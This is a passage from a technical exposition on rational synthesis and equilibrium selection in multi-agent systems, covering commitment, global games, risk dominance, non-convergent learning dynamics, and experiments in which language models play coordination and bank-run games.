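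If the seller can refuse a bid in step 3, the strategy "pick P, accept 99% and refuse 97%" solves the non-cooperative problem, since P can get the shares only by bidding 99%. But it isn't a winning strategy against an adversary, who could bid 97% out of spite.

*Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) points out that the cooperative form suits a system that can suggest strategies to its neighbours. Fisman and colleagues have in mind something like a protocol published by a standards body. A programmer who implements the standard expects to meet other programs that implement it too, and gains nothing by departing from it if it is an equilibrium. This argument is weaker for P in the game without refusals. P has no reason either to reject the suggestion or to follow it, and even a small bonus for saving the client money would lead it to bid 97%.

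Fisman and her co-authors also solve a stricter version, in which each neighbour's suggested strategy has to be *dominant*. A dominant strategy is best whatever the other neighbours do, so a neighbour doesn't have to trust the others to follow their suggestions. Many games have no such solution.

### Announcing a strategy and keeping to it

Both forms assume that the component announces its strategy first and never changes it. Only the neighbours have to play best responses, so the component's strategy can include threats that its owner would regret carrying out. This remains true even if the neighbours' strategies must be subgame-perfect.

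Suppose P now buys for itself and can resell the shares at 100% of their starting value. It earns 3% of that value if the seller accepts a bid of 97%, and 1% if the seller accepts 99%. If the seller refuses, P earns nothing and the firm can get only 95% elsewhere. P's best response to the refusal rule is to bid 99%. But if P did bid 97%, refusing would cost the firm 2% of the starting value. If the firm's staff can override the program once they see the bid, they will accept 97%, and P, expecting this, will bid 97%.

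The seller therefore gets 99% if it can commit and 97% if it can't. Brice uses the term *Stackelberg value* for the upper limit of what a component can guarantee by committing first.

P doesn't need to be certain that the seller will refuse. If P assigns probability q to the program refusing 97%, a bid of 97% earns 3 × (1 − q) on average and a bid of 99% earns 1, so P prefers to bid 99% when q is above ⅔.

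To have that much confidence, P needs to be able to read the rule, confirm that the running program contains it, and rule out a later change. A smart contract can allow all three if its code is public and nobody can replace it, but a trading firm's private program allows none of them. Past trades may not help, because as long as dealers believe in the refusal rule, they never bid 97% and the program never refuses anybody. A dealer who trades with the firm often could test the rule with one low bid. The firm would then have a reason to refuse the bid, even at a loss, to protect the prices it gets later.

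A software update creates a new component c′ with its own set of equilibria, NE(c′). Under an ordinary contract, the proof still holds if the update only changes behaviour outside the assumption A. But in rational synthesis, deleting a refusal rule that has never run can lower P's bid from 99% to 97%, so the designers have to repeat the whole check.

The possibility of an update also affects P's bid. If P thinks there is a 40% chance that the firm will remove the rule before the bid arrives, q is 0.6 and P bids 97%, even if the firm has no such plan. The firm could make updates impossible, but then it couldn't repair a flaw like Balancer's rounding error.

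### Other definitions of a reasonable neighbour

A Nash equilibrium doesn't determine what a neighbour does when two actions serve it equally well. In a *secure equilibrium*, each player wants first to meet its own goal and then, if possible, to stop the other player from meeting theirs. The dealer who buys for a client would therefore bid 97% if the seller had to accept, but 99% if the seller would refuse 97%. This definition covers a neighbour that is spiteful only when its own goal doesn't suffer, and excludes one that would sacrifice its own goal to do harm.

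Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger used this idea in 2007 for *assume-guarantee synthesis*, which constructs two components with goals φ₁ and φ₂. Together, they must meet both goals. φ₂ → φ₁ must also hold whatever system replaces the second component, and φ₁ → φ₂ must hold whatever system replaces the first. Two tit-for-tat agents pass this test because neither can keep downloading unless the other can too.

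Bloem and colleagues point out that every solution of this kind also solves the cooperative problem with Nash equilibria, but not vice versa. The dealer game without refusals is a counterexample to the converse, because P can switch from 99% to 97% and still meet its own goal while the seller misses theirs. Chatterjee and Henzinger's method handles only two components and a scheduler that decides whose turn it is. In a later extension to more players, the *doomsday equilibrium*, everyone meets their goal, and any coalition that made one player fail would make all players fail, including its own members.

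All these definitions expect neighbours to respond to particular strategies of the other players, but *admissibility* doesn't. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the other players might do, and better in at least one case. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Romain Brenguier, Jean-François Raskin and Ocan Sankur proposed building components that use an admissible strategy and succeed against all admissible strategies of their neighbours.

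This method doesn't require neighbours to know the component's strategy, but it excludes less of what they might do. For the dealer who buys for itself, bidding 97% is best if the seller accepts everything, and 99% is best if the seller refuses low bids. Both bids are admissible, so the refusal rule no longer guarantees 98%. Withdrawing is also admissible for the market makers, because each does better by leaving if it expects the other to leave.

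Véronique Bruyère, Jean-François Raskin and Clément Tamines instead treat the whole environment as one player with several goals. Once the component's strategy is fixed, a trace is *Pareto-optimal* if no other possible trace meets all the same goals and at least one more. The component has to satisfy φ on every Pareto-optimal trace. With payoffs in place of goals, a trace is Pareto-optimal if no other possible trace raises one neighbour's payoff without lowering another's.

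This test suits neighbours that coordinate. If one firm owns both market makers, it won't let both withdraw and earn 0 when both could earn 2, so the seller's liquidity property passes. The purchasing program fails because its two suppliers both earn more at $13 than at $11. If the suppliers are independent and the program buys only once, the test wrongly rules out the competitive outcome.

### How hard the search is

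Finding a suitable component is usually harder than checking one. The table shows how much time or memory is enough to solve the non-cooperative problem. A reachability goal requires a player to visit one of its target states at least once.

| Neighbours' goals | Nash responses | Subgame-perfect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, fixed number of players | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
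| Parity, fixed number of players | Polynomial memory | Exponential time |
| Parity, any number of players | Exponential time | Doubly exponential time |
| Mean payoff, several neighbours | Open | Open |
| Energy | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The cooperative problem can be much easier than the non-cooperative one. With parity goals and subgame-perfect responses, it is NP-complete for any number of players. The difficulty of the non-cooperative problem also depends on the number of neighbours. In *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024), where each player wants to reach a target at the lowest cost, the non-cooperative problem is NP-complete with one neighbour but EXPTIME-hard with two.

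The subgame-perfect results for reachability and parity goals come from Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives*. They turned the search into a game between three imaginary players:

1. The first prover chooses the component's moves.
2. The challenger proposes responses for the neighbours that would make the component fail.
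3. The second prover tries to show that those responses are not an equilibrium, by finding a neighbour that would gain by deviating, or that the component succeeds after all.

A suitable component exists if the two provers can always defeat the challenger. The first prover isn't allowed to see the argument between the second prover and the challenger. Otherwise, it could change the component's strategy to help the second prover, which would violate the commitment.

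*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) studies a much broader class of goals. A preference is *ω-automatic* if a finite automaton can read two infinite traces side by side and determine whether the player prefers the second to the first. This class includes parity goals, many combinations of goals, and even circular preferences. The cooperative problem is PSPACE-complete for this class, but the non-cooperative problem is undecidable, even when the component has only one neighbour.

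Their proof uses a game in which the component fails its specification on every trace. It can then pass only through the temptation of chaos, by leaving its neighbour without a best response. The neighbour's preferences make this possible exactly when a certain word puzzle has a solution. The aim of the puzzle is to find an infinite sequence of positions that spells out the same text from each of two lists of words. No program can solve every such puzzle. If a solution exists, the component can use it to ensure that the neighbour always has a better trace to switch to.

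The proof depends on this loophole, so it doesn't show that the problem is still undecidable if the designer also requires an equilibrium to exist. Checking a given finite-memory component is PSPACE-complete, so a designer can still propose components and test them.

The open mean-payoff case affects the verified seller, whose two market makers care about their average daily profit. Researchers have studied this problem with a single neighbour. For several neighbours, Brice lists as open whether a program can always decide if a suitable component exists, even when the component is limited to finite memory. A program could check all finite-memory components in order of size. It would eventually find a suitable component if one existed, but otherwise it would run forever.

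### Learning strategies by trial and error

Exact synthesis also needs a complete model of the game. In October 2026, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, described a method that only needs a simulator. Each agent has a goal for a finite episode and a minimum probability of meeting it. For example, an agent might have to collect an apple without getting zapped in at least 80% of episodes. The method has four steps:

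1. A program translates each goal into an automaton that tracks the agent's progress and pays a reward of 1 at the end of a successful episode. The average reward is then the probability of success.
2. The agents train together by reinforcement learning. Some versions also reuse each recorded episode by recalculating the rewards as if the automaton had started in a different state.
3. To test whether the strategies are close to an equilibrium, the researchers freeze all but one agent, train that agent further and measure its improvement. They repeat this for every agent and add up the gains. If the total exceeds 0.05, they train the whole group for longer.
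4. They freeze all the strategies and measure success in new episodes. With 1,000 episodes, the estimate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true probability with 95% confidence.

They tested several learning algorithms on eight games. The table shows only the agent with the highest success rate in each game, so it makes the agents as a group look better than they were.

| Game | Selected agent's goal | Required | Achieved | Total gains from deviating |
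|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 2 players | Keep the intruder from its target | 10% | 97.9% | 0.000 |
| Pursuit, 3 players | Reach the target without a collision | 10% | 97.5% | 0.008 |
| Capture, 2 players | Avoid the guard and all collisions | 50% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Capture, 3 players | Avoid the guard and all collisions | 80% | 96.9% | 0.002 |
| Coins | Collect its own colour first | 40% | 50.3% | 0.044 |
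| Stag hunt | Settle into coordinated hunting | 90% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Harvest, 4 players | Collect an apple without getting zapped | 80% | 81.7% | 0.206 |
| Territory | Make the first sole claim | 25% | 92.3% | 0.031 |

The harvest result is the weakest. Its confidence interval runs from 77.4% to 86.0%, so the agent may not meet the 80% requirement. The gains from deviating are also well above 0.05.

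In the two-player capture game, the guard was supposed to catch the intruder in at least 30% of episodes. The researchers calculated that the intruder can limit the capture rate to about 13%, and that the rate can't exceed about 18% in any strategy pair that meets their 0.05 tolerance, so more training would not have helped. Learning alone couldn't have shown this, because failing to find a suitable strategy doesn't prove that none exists.

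The method addresses the cooperative problem. It produces one set of strategies and does not rule out other equilibria in which the agent fails. Adalat and colleagues prove that one of their algorithms, Nash-Q, converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions, but it finished only on the stag hunt and was still running after 96 hours on the other games.

The equilibrium test is also much weaker than a proof. Further training may miss a profitable deviation, and the measured gains are noisy. With two agents and 32 test episodes per comparison, the researchers calculate a possible error of about 0.52, roughly ten times the tolerance of 0.05. By the same formula, reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 3,500 episodes, and the result would still cover only the deviations that training had found.

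The success rates are better supported, but they apply only while every agent keeps its frozen strategy. The guard's 97.9% success rate in the pursuit game was measured against one trained intruder, and an intruder that kept learning could lower it.

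## When a game has several equilibria

Knowing that the neighbours are rational often isn't enough to predict what they will do. In the market-maker game, one equilibrium is for both market makers to stay and another is for both to withdraw. The seller recovers 98.9% in the first and 94.7% in the second.

A market maker's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If it thinks the other will stay with probability q, staying earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on average and withdrawing earns 0, so it stays if q is at least ⅓. If prices become more volatile and a maker that stays alone loses 4 instead of 1, staying earns 2q − 4(1 − q) = 6q − 4, and q has to be at least ⅔. Both staying and both withdrawing are still equilibria, but a maker that is unsure about the other now has a good reason to withdraw. In general, the threshold for q is L/(2 + L), where L is the loss from staying alone.

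### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten described two ways to rank equilibria. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it gives every player a higher payoff. Both players staying payoff-dominates both withdrawing, however large L is.

*Risk dominance* compares what the players would lose by deviating from each equilibrium. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare say that, with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. A maker who deviates alone from the both-stay equilibrium loses 2, so the product is 4. A maker who deviates alone from the both-withdraw equilibrium loses L, so the product is L². Staying is risk-dominant if L is below 2, and withdrawing is risk-dominant if L is above 2. In a symmetric game like this one, the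 risk-dominant action is also the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to stay or withdraw.

A finer measure is *p-dominance*. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's strategy is a best response whenever that player assigns a probability of at least p to the others playing their equilibrium strategies. The equilibrium in which both stay is ⅓-dominant when L is 1 and ⅔-dominant when L is 4.

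### Global games

Payoff dominance and risk dominance disagree whenever L exceeds 2. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives a reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome. In a *global game*, each player sees the payoffs with a slight error and doesn't know exactly what the others saw. The paper proves that in games with two players and two actions, rational players must follow risk dominance as the errors shrink to zero.

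The argument is easiest to follow in a version of the linear example from *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000). Suppose each of two market makers earns x if both stay and x − 6 if it stays alone. The high-loss game is the case x = 2. Each maker sees only its own estimate of x.

1. A maker whose estimate is below 0 withdraws, because it expects to lose money even if the other stays.
2. A maker whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. The other therefore withdraws with probability at least ½, and staying would earn at most −3 on average. So makers with estimates slightly above 0 withdraw too.
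3. Both makers can work this out, which pushes the boundary up again. It stops at 3, where a maker who gives the other a 50% chance of staying expects to earn 3 − ½ × 6 = 0.
4. A maker whose estimate is above 6 stays whatever the other does. The same reasoning from that end brings the boundary down to 3.

Each maker stays only if its estimate is above 3. The true value is 2, so with small errors both withdraw, although both would have earned 2 by staying. In the original game, a maker earns 3 less by staying alone than by staying with the other, so the boundary for the estimate is 1.5 and both stay. If a maker that stays alone loses L, the boundary is (2 + L)/2, which is above the true value of 2 exactly when L is above 2.

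Larger errors weaken the prediction. If the estimates in the original game have a standard error of 0.5, each maker has a 16% chance of seeing a value below 1.5 and withdrawing, so both stay only 71% of the time.

Morris and Shin applied the idea to speculative attacks on currencies in 1998. They found that with many players, each can reach the equilibrium choice by assuming that the share of other players who stay is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and choosing the best action on that assumption.

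### What players have to know

The result assumes that staying becomes more attractive as more of the others stay, that everybody knows how the errors arise, and that each maker thinks it possible that one action is best whatever the other does. Uncertainty about L alone doesn't satisfy the last assumption, because a maker who is sure the other will stay earns 2 by staying, however large L is. There must also be some chance that staying loses money even if both makers stay.

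The players' private estimates must also be accurate compared with what they all know publicly. Let σ be the standard error of each private estimate and τ that of a public forecast, both divided by the extra cost of staying alone. Morris and Shin showed that their example has a single equilibrium, whatever the forecast, if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

In the original game, with a private error of 0.5 and a public forecast error of 1, the left side of the condition is 1.25, well below 2π ≈ 6.28, so the game has only one equilibrium. If the forecast error is also 0.5, the left side is 24, and the game has several equilibria again when the forecast is close to 1.5.

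Even when there is only one equilibrium, a public forecast affects behaviour more than its accuracy would justify. If the forecast with an error of 1 predicts x = 0, the boundary rises from 1.5 to about 2.5. A maker who takes the forecast into account and still expects x to be 2 now withdraws, because the other maker has seen the same forecast and probably has a lower estimate.

Market prices are public signals too, and they can restore the multiple equilibria. Morris and Shin (2007) list this among recent criticisms of the theory in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*. They explain that more accurate private information makes prices more informative, so it can destroy the uniqueness it was supposed to produce. This is a serious objection for market makers, who watch prices all day.

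Shared information can improve the worst case. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) describes a two-player bank run in which making the players' signals more correlated removes the equilibrium with the most withdrawals. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves that in many games with more players or actions, small errors in the players' signals still leave a single outcome, but which outcome it is can depend on fine details of the errors.

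### The folk theorem

A game usually has more equilibria when the same players repeat it. The *folk theorem* applies when there is no known last round. If the players are patient enough, a Nash equilibrium can produce any combination of average payoffs that some mix of actions can achieve, as long as each player gets more than it could secure if the others punished it as harshly as possible. A similar theorem holds for subgame-perfect equilibria, with a mild extra condition when there are more than two players.

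Repeated play can make a property fail that passed in a one-day game. The liquidity property passed A-Nash in the one-day game where a lone market maker earns 1. But suppose the makers meet every day, and both stay for two days and withdraw on the third. If either deviates, the other withdraws for good. Each maker averages 2 × ⅔ ≈ 1.33 a day under this pattern and would earn 1 a day after breaking it. Keeping to the pattern is a best response if a maker values tomorrow's profit at 62% or more of today's. The seller's guarantee then fails every third day, so a proof about a single day doesn't carry over to makers who expect to meet again.

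In theory, a known last day removes such patterns if the one-day game has only one equilibrium. Nobody can punish anyone after the last day, so the players choose the one-day equilibrium on that day, and by the same reasoning on every earlier day. Language models don't reliably reason this way. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the theory predicts no cooperation. In the games that tested cooperation, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten.

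Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They also changed sharply between versions, for example from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. A neighbour's routine model upgrade could therefore change the outcome of a repeated game even if the payoffs stay the same.

### Experiments with people

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared laboratory sessions where everyone saw the same payoff information with sessions where each person saw a private signal. Behaviour was about equally predictable in both, although it should have been harder to predict with shared information, where the theory allows several equilibria, than with private signals, where it allows only one. People chose by thresholds in both kinds of session, and with shared information their thresholds moved somewhat towards the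 payoff-dominant equilibrium.

Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, tested the theory's prediction against a simple rule, which is to assume that every possible share of the other players choosing an action is equally likely. The two agree in symmetric games, where they predict a high proportion of choices. In games with asymmetric players, the simple rule predicted individual choices better. The theory is therefore useful for predicting choices in symmetric games, but people probably don't make those choices by following the reasoning in the proof.

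People also coordinate on *focal points*, options that stand out for reasons unrelated to payoffs. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave language models 28 questions from an earlier experiment in which about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had tried to pick the same answer as a stranger. Over 90 runs per question, the models roughly matched people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where good answers often depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help, and one model often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

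### Which equilibria language models reach

The closest experiment to the market-maker game is a simulated bank run in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026). Fifteen depositors, all run by the same model, decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. Each gets 1 per unit by withdrawing, or 1.114 by staying to the end if the bank survives. The bank failed in 77% of 35 episodes. It failed all five times with four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, but survived all five times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The payoffs were the same for every model, so no theory based only on payoffs could have predicted both results.

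The design may exaggerate how often models run on the bank. Depositors reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation drew their actions from it. The published parameters imply that the bank becomes insolvent once about 8.5 of its 15 units have left. If every depositor reported a 7% probability in every round, about 8.7 units would leave on average, so the bank could become insolvent even though the depositors mostly wanted to stay.

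Other results look more encouraging. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in a *stag hunt*, where hunting stag yields 4 if enough players join and 0 otherwise, and hunting hare always yields 2. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, enough players chose stag in 97% of rounds when the researchers secretly reversed one player's choice. But this doesn't show that the models prefer payoff dominance to risk dominance, because the global-games rule also selects stag here. A player who thinks every number of other stag hunters is equally likely sees a 60% chance of success, and so expects 2.4 from stag and 2 from hare.

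Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tested GPT-5 in a game with only one equilibrium. Fifty agents each decided whether to join a project that became more valuable as others joined. When the agents had no history to learn from, the number who joined typically differed from the equilibrium number by 6.7 when their payoffs depended weakly on one another and by 14.0 when that dependence was three times as strong. Even a unique equilibrium was therefore a poor forecast in the kind of game that selection theories are meant for.

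Language models can also do worse than every equilibrium. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game in which players pay into a fund and risk losing what they have left if it misses its target. When that risk is between 50% and 100%, the game has equilibria in which the group reaches the target and a worse one in which nobody pays. Copies of Qwen3-235B did worse than the worst equilibrium in all 40 games, usually because they paid and still missed the target. Grok 4.20 did so in 93% of games by overpaying, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A component that passes A-Nash has no guarantee in the games that ended below the worst equilibrium.

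### Components built for different equilibria

Suppose each market maker can cover only the morning or the afternoon. If they cover different halves of the day, each earns 2. If they cover the same half, they compete for the same orders and each earns 0. The game has two equilibria in deterministic strategies, and in both a market maker is always available to trade. The property "the seller can always find a buyer" therefore passes A-Nash.

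Now two firms each build a verified market-making program. Each firm proves that its program earns 2 by covering mornings if the other covers afternoons. Both proofs are correct and both programs follow an equilibrium strategy, but neither covers afternoons, so each earns 0 and the seller finds nobody in the afternoon. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such mismatches can have arbitrarily bad outcomes.

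*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. Both players gain 10 if the guess is correct and lose 10 if it is wrong. The first player can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses nothing, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that the second can see the animal. Either "light on means cat" or "light on means dog" works perfectly if the players agree. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the first convention and did well with copies of itself. In a recorded game with GPT-5.2, which took the light to mean "dog", the pair failed. Each model's reasoning described its own convention as the usual or natural one.

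Removing the wall guarantees a payoff of 5 whichever convention the partner has in mind. Two smaller models found this option unaided, and the larger ones took it consistently after the researchers gave every player the same written principles for coordinating with strangers. A component's designers can look for a similar strategy that works tolerably under each equilibrium its neighbours might be following. Such a strategy earns less when everyone would have agreed anyway. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) found the same trade-off in a stag hunt between learning agents. Agents that had settled on hare earned less, but lost little when their partner behaved unexpectedly.

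Using the same model everywhere doesn't work in every game. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing a copy of themselves, and scored the results on a scale where −1 is the worst outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best outcome. In games where the players had to choose different actions, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5, because identical reasoning led both copies to the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

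### Covering every equilibrium or predicting one

With A-Nash, the designer doesn't have to predict which equilibrium will occur, but very different risks can give the same result. Both makers withdrawing is an equilibrium whenever L, the loss to a maker who stays alone, is above zero, so the seller fails A-Nash whether that loss is 0.01 or 100. When the loss is 0.01, a maker withdraws only if it thinks the other has less than a 0.5% chance of staying. That threshold rises to 98% when the loss is 100.

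Risk dominance and global games separate these cases, but only under assumptions about what the neighbours know and how they reason. Designers can rarely check those assumptions in a live market, and the language-model experiments give little reason to think they hold for AI neighbours. Learning may lead to a different equilibrium, since *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that the learners' attitude to risk can decide the long-run outcome. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* research agenda lists the right solution concept for interactions between AIs as an open question.

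Covering every equilibrium is the better starting point for a safety guarantee, but the morning-and-afternoon example shows that the check should go further. It can also allow each neighbour to use a strategy from a different equilibrium, which would have exposed the gap in the afternoon. In a repeated game, however, there are so many equilibrium strategies, by the folk theorem, that this check nearly treats every neighbour as an adversary.

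Selection theories are more useful for comparing designs. If the seller can place its orders so that a lone market maker loses 1 instead of 4, the makers need only ⅓ confidence in each other instead of ⅔. The firm can state that figure in the contract as an assumption about its neighbours' beliefs, but the seller will still fail A-Nash.

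## When learning never settles into an equilibrium

Checking every equilibrium, or predicting one by a rule such as risk dominance, makes sense only if the neighbours reach an equilibrium. The usual argument is that they will learn to, by adjusting to one another until none of them can gain by adjusting further. If that process never ends, a component that passes A-Nash may have no guarantee, because the check covers only equilibria.

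### Learners that circle each other

Suppose two players choose numbers x and y, and the first then pays the second xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. In *gradient play*, each player repeatedly moves a little in the direction that would have improved its last payoff. With a step size of 0.1, the first player lowers x by 0.1y while the second raises y by 0.1x. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

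(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²),

because the cross terms cancel. The distance therefore grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 in 100 steps. The players go round the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, further out each time. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0, and a component's proof assumes that x stays between −1.5 and 1.5, the assumption fails at step 92.

Smaller steps slow the spiral. With a step size of 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to go as far round, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by only 5%. If they adjust continuously, they circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

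*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that a large family of learning rules behaves this way. Under these rules, a player favours the actions that would have earned the most so far, but a penalty discourages it from relying on one action. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. If the players adjust continuously, their strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, from almost every starting point. The proof uses a quantity that stays constant during play, as x² + y² does for a point moving around a circle centred at the origin.

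If no equilibrium uses certain actions, the players gradually drop those actions and cycle among the rest. They can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and no player randomizes in it.

The unchanging quantity could be useful in a proof. On the circle, x can never exceed its starting distance from the equilibrium, so a designer could write that limit into a contract without assuming that the learners converge. But real learners adjust in steps, and even with the small steps above, x eventually exceeds the limit.

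### Shapley's cycle

In *fictitious play*, an older learning rule, each player chooses the best response to the frequencies of the other's past choices. Julia Robinson had proved that these frequencies converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that they may not converge in other games, even when each player has only three actions.

In Shapley's numerical example, two players each pick 1, 2 or 3. The first player earns one point if the numbers match. The second earns one point if its number is one below the first's, counting 3 as one below 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3.

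Suppose both players start with 1. The second player eventually switches to 3, the first follows, the second switches to 2, and play continues through six pairs of choices before returning to the start. Each run of the same pair lasts about 1.466 times as long as the one before, so each full cycle takes about ten times as long as the previous one. When a run ends, it makes up about 32% of the whole history, which is why even the long-run frequencies never settle.

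The players earn more by cycling than they would at the equilibrium, so they have no obvious reason to stop. In every round of the cycle, one of them earns 1, whereas at the equilibrium neither earns anything a third of the time. But if a component needs its neighbours to change their choices at least once every 1,000 rounds, the cycling will eventually make it fail. At the equilibrium, the players would be very unlikely to repeat the same choices for that long.

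Cycles are easier to describe than disorder. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) notes that a different learning rule, the replicator dynamic, reaches the same six-sided cycle in Shapley's game. If designers can compute such a cycle, they could check the component against it as well as against the equilibria.

### Learning without knowing the others' payoffs

Both examples use particular learning rules, so a better rule might still converge. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, ruled out a much broader class. They call a rule *uncoupled* if a player's adjustment depends on its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs:

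ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x is the list of current strategies, uᵢ is player i's payoff function and ẋᵢ is the rate at which player i changes its strategy. Market makers normally have to learn this way, since they rarely know one another's costs and positions.

One of their proofs uses a game with three players and two actions, in which player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A number *a*, close to 1, describes how much player 3 values one kind of mismatch compared with the other.

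1. At equilibrium, player 1 has to make player 3 indifferent, so its probability of choosing the first action is a/(1 + a). This is 50% if *a* is 1 and 52.4% if *a* is 1.1. The other two players choose at 50% in both cases.
2. Player 1 doesn't know *a*. When the others are at 50%, its rule must leave it at 50% in case *a* is 1, and at 52.4% in case *a* is 1.1. The same goes for every probability nearby.
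3. Player 1 therefore has no tendency to return to 50% after a small push. By the same argument, neither do the others.
4. If an equilibrium is stable in the sense Hart and Mas-Colell require, the players' tendencies to correct themselves must add up to something positive. Here they add up to zero, so the equilibrium can't be stable.

The theorem states that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule leads to a stable equilibrium in every game of certain families, even though each game has only one equilibrium. It holds whether or not the players are trying to increase their payoffs. But it doesn't show that learning fails in any particular game, and it doesn't cover programs that can read one another's goals from their code.

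Randomness changes the result. In a follow-up, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can be sure of eventually reaching a Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies, if the game has one. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) proves that a simple random rule also reaches one in all but a vanishingly small fraction of large games that have such an equilibrium. Both results concern where play ends up, so a component still needs a guarantee that covers the period before play gets there.

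### Hard computation and impossible convergence

The search for an equilibrium can take a very long time. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, and later work extended this to games with two players. If any program could find equilibria in polynomial time for all games, every problem in PPAD could be solved in polynomial time, which most researchers doubt. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) concludes that if a central program that knows all the payoffs can't find an equilibrium quickly, simple learning rules can't do so in general either. This is a worst-case result about large games, and the market makers' game is small enough to solve by hand.

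Learning can converge slowly to an equilibrium that is very hard to compute, because each step towards it can be easy. But *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that some games rule out even slow convergence, under the following definition. A deterministic, continuous rule that leaves players where they are at every Nash equilibrium is *Nash convergent* if there is a continuous measure of progress that falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria in one connected set. The paper gives a two-player game, with three actions for each player, that has no Nash-convergent rule, even if the players know each other's payoffs.

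The equilibria of that game form a closed loop. If V fell everywhere else, play would continuously shrink the whole space of strategies into a thin ring around the loop. That is impossible, because the ring has a hole, the space of strategies doesn't, and a continuous process of this kind can't create one.

Games with a loop of equilibria depend on exact coincidences in the payoffs. For games without such coincidences, a Nash-convergent rule always exists, because players can pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it, though they would first have to compute it. The impossibility also extends to approximate equilibria, where it holds for a range of similar payoffs rather than one exact set. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier preprint by the same researchers, gives a tolerance of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The approximate version assumes that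 players stop at every approximate equilibrium. Neither version covers rules that involve chance.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle is therefore computation. They conjecture that if some rule converged in every game and each of its steps took polynomial time, then every problem in PPAD would be easy. They prove a weaker version, in which a rule that also comes with an easily computed measure of progress would make PPAD equal to CLS, a class researchers believe is smaller. They also show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle the full conjecture.

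For now, a designer can't cite any theorem that ordinary learning reaches equilibrium in all games, but a practical learning rule that does so may still exist.

### Chaos in simulations

Learning can also be *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially and make long-range forecasts useless. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two players who learn rock–paper–scissors by using successful moves more often. Play was regular when ties scored zero. When one player instead gained 0.5 from a tie and the other lost 0.5, which kept the game zero-sum, four of the five starting points with published measurements led to chaotic play. In the most chaotic case, a small error grew tenfold about every 37 units of time, so an error of one in a million would ruin a forecast after roughly 220 units.

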